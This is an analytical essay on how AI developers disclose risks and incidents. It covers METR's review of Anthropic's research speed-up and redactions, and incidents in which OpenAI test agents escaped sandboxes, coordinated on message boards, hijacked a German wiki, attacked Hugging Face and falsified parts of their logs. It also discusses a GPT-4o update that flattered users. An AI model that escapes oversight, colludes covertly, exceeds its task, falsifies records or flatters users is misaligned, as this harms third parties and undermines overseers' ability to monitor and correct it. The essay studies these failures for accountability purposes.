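From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. METR's list of what Anthropic offered includes training metrics, the computing power used in each area, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed. In October, Anthropic also gave METR researchers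 the same access to internal systems that its employees have, for use in safety reviews, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026).

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

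The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only part of the uncertainty. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how hard the benchmark tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

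METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, then without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. One researcher at Anthropic thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, but the staff as a whole had no agreed view.

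Asking the employees would have given outsiders a very different impression. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR was right to treat this as very loose evidence, since programmers in its earlier trial had badly misjudged their own speed. Even someone who finishes an experiment 12 times faster may still wait a week for computing time or find that the experiment wasn't worth running.

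News reports left out some of this detail. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by saying that Anthropic is developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year ago, without mentioning that the estimate covers only well-specified tasks and ranges from 1.3 to 3.

### The evidence that METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact anything in the report that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In the earlier Frontier Risk Report, by contrast, METR said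 that almost none of the hidden information mattered to its conclusions.

Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published benchmarks, which may be right. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers were very unsure how to combine it. A second opinion matters most when evidence is ambiguous, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can give one here. METR says readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

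Liam Byrne, chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the full version. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a reply dated 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

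The same day, Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne makes a good argument that the danger of competitors learning from the report is a reason not to publish it, but not a reason to withhold it from a committee that agrees to secrecy. Anthropic could reply that parliamentary committees are not built to protect trade secrets and that a leak can't be undone. It could still offer a supervised reading or let a second technical evaluator see the same material. In the United States, Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the company.

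### One risk report in two versions

METR's access also made it possible to compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In the public version of its August 2026 report on the risks of its models, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

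The public sentence was probably true and was Anthropic's honest best guess, but it was misleading. A reader who sees "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably imagine anything from 1.2 to 1.8 and would not suspect that the company thought it might already have passed 2. Someone had to read both documents to discover this, because no outsider could have found it by testing Anthropic's models.

The difference mattered for Anthropic's own safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but said they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected of future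 models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

METR (2026) had reached a similar split verdict on an earlier report, Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. That evidence included a staff survey that was too small, had badly framed questions and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its confidence on its own tests and on the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a whole field. A careful member of the public would therefore have been right to find the February report unconvincing, but that would not have been a good reason to conclude that the model was dangerous.

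Redactions aren't always a problem. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) compared redacted and unredacted drafts and found the cuts justified on balance. But an outside review can also assess a company's conclusion without assessing its decision to withhold evidence. Anthropic's February report relied heavily on private evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

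### Should the evidence be public as well as the verdict?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks a verdict from a trusted evaluator isn't enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" AI companies' safety claims, because most of the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. She therefore thinks evaluators should act more like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

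Cotra accepts that readers will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but readers should not also have to trust evaluators' judgement on every difficult question. An honest evaluator can misread the data, and a second expert can catch the mistake only by seeing the data too.

Cotra expects three benefits from publication. Companies would learn safety methods from each other in enough detail to copy them, which is legally and socially hard to arrange in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than employees from moving fast, could join the debate. The public could judge the evaluators, so a company couldn't simply hire a friendly one.

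The first benefit is the hardest to reconcile with the Anthropic assessment. Everyone should want competitors to copy a method for keeping a model under control. But a detailed account of how a company doubled its speed might help its rivals do the same, because the evidence about the risk may be nearly the same as instructions for increasing it. People who fear an uncontrolled race should want rivals to speed up even less than Anthropic does.

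Anthropic also benefits commercially from keeping the recipe secret, so outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions it would have made for safety alone. Some of the hidden evidence, such as a rounded figure or a rough trend, may be harmless to publish. METR can judge this better than anyone else outside the company, but it doesn't decide what is published.

A more practical argument for confidentiality is that companies let evaluators in voluntarily, so METR would probably see much less if it insisted on publishing everything. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if there would otherwise be no report. This argument is a fair defence of METR's choice under current rules but a much weaker defence of the rules themselves, because a law that gave evaluators a right of access would remove the company's main source of leverage.

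Cotra concedes that perfect openness isn't possible. METR's own report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but left out the prompts and code. But the other two benefits remain even when a lot is redacted. Outside scientists and the public can do a lot with partial data, as long as someone other than the company has checked that the missing part doesn't contradict the rest.

### A secret with a good reason

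*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026), published on 5 December 2026, describes a much clearer example of justified secrecy. While testing unreleased models, each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first. They have not named the algorithms or published the methods, and they say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public.

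Anyone who could check the mathematical evidence of a weakness in cryptography could also start working on an attack, and replacing the cryptography in banks, phones and hospital equipment takes years. Attackers who learned only the name of the affected algorithm would know where to look, and they might have capable AI models of their own.

The public also has confirmation from Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed. The agency said the discovery is new and valid and affects algorithms now in use, as The Record (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. It too saw no immediate threat. The agency has the expertise to judge the claim and owns no shares in either company. METR played a similar role at Anthropic, but a government agency doesn't need a developer's goodwill to keep operating.

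Secrecy still has drawbacks. People who run computer systems can't tell whether theirs are affected, and Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the news. *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (Bloomingbit, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that a standard widely used in online finance is safe, so some information is already coming out piecemeal.

This drawback is tolerable because people can protect themselves without knowing the secret. According to the two companies, the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch to those standards by the middle of 2027. The hypothetical hospital could ask its suppliers tomorrow to do the same for its patients' records, without learning which algorithm is weak or why. It can't prepare for the pace of AI research in the same way,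 because the right precautions depend on how fast the models are really improving.

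## Incidents and how outsiders learned of them

Anthropic and OpenAI could choose when to announce the weaknesses they had found in cryptography. A company has less control over the news when its AI does damage outside the company, because someone else may notice first. Outsiders can better judge how far to count on developers for warnings by asking when each failure began, who knew about it at each stage, and how much the first public account left out.

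### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, gave each one a task, and tried to keep them away from the internet and from one another. It also turned off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full abilities. Some of the agents got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face in search of material that might help them pass the test.

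Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July. Three days later it announced that an AI agent had broken in, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert about odd activity inside OpenAI's systems led to an investigation, and on 20 July staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials that connected the two cases. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

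Disclosure came a day after discovery, which is fast, but the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August moved the start of the events back by two months. On 12 May an agent in a training run had left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and the notes grew into a message board. In late May an internal team saw agents using the board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the hacking test but decided they didn't need to stop the run. In early July the agents overloaded one of OpenAI's internal services and took it down. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, four days before the agents compromised Hugging Face.

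When OpenAI knew depends on which people at the company you mean. One team had seen the behaviour about six weeks before the attack, but by OpenAI's account, the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what the message board meant. This is Thompson's problem of many hands within a single company. If an executive says "we didn't know", that may be true of the executives but mislead people into thinking that nobody at the company knew.

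OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals should have triggered a response sooner. It also claims that the company's current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But that monitoring wasn't running on these tests, and OpenAI had since improved its techniques with hindsight. The claim is therefore weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next incident, which may look different.

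### How the first account changed

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, it added that the second model was a research prototype never meant for release, and that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services. The Record noted that OpenAI had not at first said what data the agents reached or how long they had access. At a security conference in early August, OpenAI's executives first made public that agents had been passing notes for months (Fortune, 2026).

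In July, the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* referred to two agents. In August, its *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) presented the new figure as a sign that the attack was much larger than people had believed. The attack was indeed larger, but the earlier figure came from a misreading of OpenAI's statement, which had named two *models*. A company can run thousands of agents on one model at the same time. Nobody had hidden that fact, but readers had to know it to understand the statement.

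The figure of 700 comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

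OpenAI's July statement described models "hyperfocused" on stealing solutions to the test, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. They already had a way to produce the answers, but expected the program to reject any answer they had obtained by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the attack could not have raised their scores. Hiding the answers better would not have removed this motive for the attack.

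The investigation was much better than none, but OpenAI set its limits. OpenAI chose the dates 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier events in training and the agents' later takeover of some of OpenAI's own systems. METR agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. On the first visit, METR worked from about 285 records of agents' activity that OpenAI had selected. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited it back twice. METR eventually had about 1,300 records and substantially revised its report. A reader of the first draft would have had no way to tell that its account was poorer.

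Even 1,300 records were far too many for three people to read, since many ran to millions of words or word fragments. METR gave most of the reading to AI agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR checked what it could by hand, found several mistakes and expects that others remain. The records also weren't fully reliable, because in about 7% of them agents had falsified small parts of their own logs, apparently to see whether they could.

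Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a homeland security subcommittee, complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR said that, apart from the removals it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. But METR was describing its own report, and it had not seen OpenAI's before publication. The office of Rep. Casar called OpenAI's written answers to Congress insufficient because the company had not released the agents' logs.

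Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that, according to Hawley, Sam Altman declined an invitation. METR's president did testify, telling the senators that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what people have observed from AI systems (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). He was a good person to supply it, but METR's direct evidence about this attack came from visits that OpenAI had allowed. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams complained that outside scrutiny in general depends on companies' permission, and proposed a federal body that could compel companies to hand over documents, much as crash investigators can.

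### The wiki that OpenAI left out

On 4 September, nine days after OpenAI published its report, outside researchers revealed that the company's agents had also taken over DseWiki, a German programming site that anyone can edit. The agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and succeeded on 24 May, according to tbreak (2026). Counts of the messages they left range from 15,000 to 18,000. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, which helps explain why nobody raised the alarm.

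The researchers found the messages by searching the open web, not through a monitoring system (Stan, 2026, *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*). OpenAI had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that it knew even before the Hugging Face attack, because someone visited the wiki from OpenAI's internet addresses just before the agents stopped posting. That evidence is circumstantial, but if he is right, OpenAI kept quiet for at least about eight weeks.

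Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* that unnamed employees said executives had pressed them not to talk, and that OpenAI denied its lawyers had pressured anyone. OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the wiki. It argued that the episode resembled others it had already disclosed, and that the industry has no standard for reporting such behaviour.

The first argument has some merit. OpenAI's August post had described agents leaving notes for each other in outside systems, and a footnote in METR's report mentioned improvised message boards dating back to May. But OpenAI illustrated the behaviour with an example it called hypothetical, when it could have named a real website belonging to someone else. The general description gave the owners of such sites no reason to check their pages.

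The omission also made the Hugging Face attack harder to judge. OpenAI's technical report attributed the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible hacking tasks. In *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), Ars Technica at first assumed the wiki messages came from a hacking test too. Mowshowitz says the agents that wrote them had ordinary web-search tasks. If so, agents can start to collude without a hacking test, and the confluence was less rare than readers of OpenAI's report would have thought.

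People found more sites once they knew what to look for. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding further meeting places, and Fortune (2026) reports that one was a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its records. It announced on 5 October that agents it believed were OpenAI's had made unapproved edits, tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool, and may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) adds that the foundation found no sign of compromised data. The foundation took about five months to connect the outage to a possible cause.

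In August, before the wiki story broke, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) had argued that the public knew of such failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. That was slightly unfair to Hugging Face, which had announced its break-in before OpenAI did, and the wiki researchers soon showed that outsiders can sometimes discover such failures themselves. But both cases left traces outside OpenAI, so they give no reason to think that outsiders would hear about an incident that stayed inside a company's own network.

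### Is "rogue" the right word?

Many reporters wrote that the agents had gone rogue. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributes the claim to OpenAI, although the word "rogue" doesn't appear in the company's statement of 21 July.

Critics object that it makes the attack sound like a machine's rebellion, and so directs attention away from the people who set up the test. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, told Congress that the incident arose from decisions OpenAI made. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that the incident involved a system of tools, permissions, network connections and monitoring, as well as a model. The details support the critics, because OpenAI had disabled safeguards, left its best monitors off and kept the run going after an alert. The test's 898 tasks also included 198 that no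 OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test.

The word "rogue" is partly justified, because nobody told the agents to attack another company. Unlike faulty equipment, some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and then did it anyway, while others called it "clearly unethical" and refused. "Unauthorised" is probably the better word, because it describes what the agents did without implying that OpenAI's decisions played no part. An outsider who hears "rogue" is likely to ask only whether the model is dangerous, and may not ask who read the alert on 27 June.

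### Three other incidents

The car company Cruise had a much simpler incident to report. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Many Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. That day the company showed officials a video but did not mention the dragging aloud, and a poor internet connection interrupted some of the showings. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports to the federal road safety agency. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and received the full footage on 13 October. Most of the public found out on 24 October, when the department suspended Cruise's permits.

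A law firm hired by Cruise concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. But that November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation. Officials needed to see the rest of the video before they could act, but they did not need to know why the taxi had moved. Engineers took longer to learn that its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

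Users discovered the flattery in a GPT-4o update almost as soon as OpenAI did. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025, users were posting absurd examples within days, and the company began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI first explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. On 2 May it added that some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had given more weight to the standard tests, which looked good, and to a small trial in which users liked the new version. It had no test specifically for flattery. Publishing those results would have falsely reassured outsiders, because the flattery that made the model worse may also have made people rate it more highly.

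The UK AI Security Institute has published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its own cyber testing. METR cites the report as evidence that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, which makes it harder to attribute the OpenAI case to one company's carelessness. A public institute has no product to sell, so it loses less than a developer does by admitting that a test went wrong.

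The table sets out who knew what, and when, in the four cases that began with a company.

| Case | Failure began | Company knew | Affected people or regulators knew | Public knew | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | First notes in May 2026, attack on 11 July | Warning signs in late May, link to the attack on 20 July | Break-in by 13 July, OpenAI's role on 20 July | Break-in on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July | Not yet understood by those in charge |
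| German wiki | May 2026 | Weeks before September, perhaps by early July | Unclear | 4 September | Withheld |
| GPT-4o update | 25 April 2025 | Testers' doubts before release, problem clear within days | Within days | Within days | Hard to interpret |
| Cruise | 2 October 2023 | By the next morning | Full video reached California's regulator by 13 October | 24 October | Withheld |

The last column simplifies some of the incidents. OpenAI did not know in mid-July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but it later withheld the logs that Casar had asked for. The institute's incident came to light through testing, so it belongs mostly with the facts that nobody knew beforehand. A duty to report would have helped most with Cruise and the wiki, but little with the flattery, because OpenAI had not recognised that it had anything to report.

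### What collections of incidents can show

Several organisations collect reports like these. One well-documented case shows that a failure is possible, and a collection can also show which failures recur and how long they stay hidden. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, and that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

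A collection of incidents includes only those that became public, so the recorded delays are shorter than the true ones. The wiki took more than three months to reach the public and the Wikimedia edits took longer, but an incident from last spring that is still secret isn't included in any average.

The entries can also be wrong. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor with AI-written summaries. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the wiki incident to May 2023. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. A third entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines the wiki incident with the attack on Hugging Face. There was only one wiki takeover, in 2026, but anyone who counted entries by year would find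 takeovers in 2023 and 2024.

Correcting the entries still wouldn't give a failure rate. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures reported

Outsiders usually can't tell from incident counts which AI product is more dangerous, because they don't know how often each is used or what share of its mistakes is reported. Suppose hospitals use one summarising assistant ten million times a year, and it makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 uses. If staff report 5% of those 100 mistakes, an incident database gains five entries. A second assistant makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 uses, but hospitals use it only a million times a year. It also makes 100 mistakes, but staff report only 1% of them, so the database gains one entry. Judged by the database, the first assistant looks five times as dangerous as the second, although its rate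 of dangerous mistakes is a tenth as high.

Knowing the total number of agents in a single incident doesn't solve this. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack. If "tens of thousands" is accurate, there were at least 20,000 agents in total, so at most about 3.5% joined. But the agents had their safeguards removed, and many were stuck on impossible tasks, so outsiders can infer almost nothing from that share about an agent that books someone's flights.

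Robotaxis are one of the few AI products for which outsiders can calculate a crash rate, because American companies have to report crashes and California also collects mileage. The rate still depends on what the companies report. Cruise reported its collision to federal regulators within days, but only as a crash in which a taxi had hit a pedestrian.
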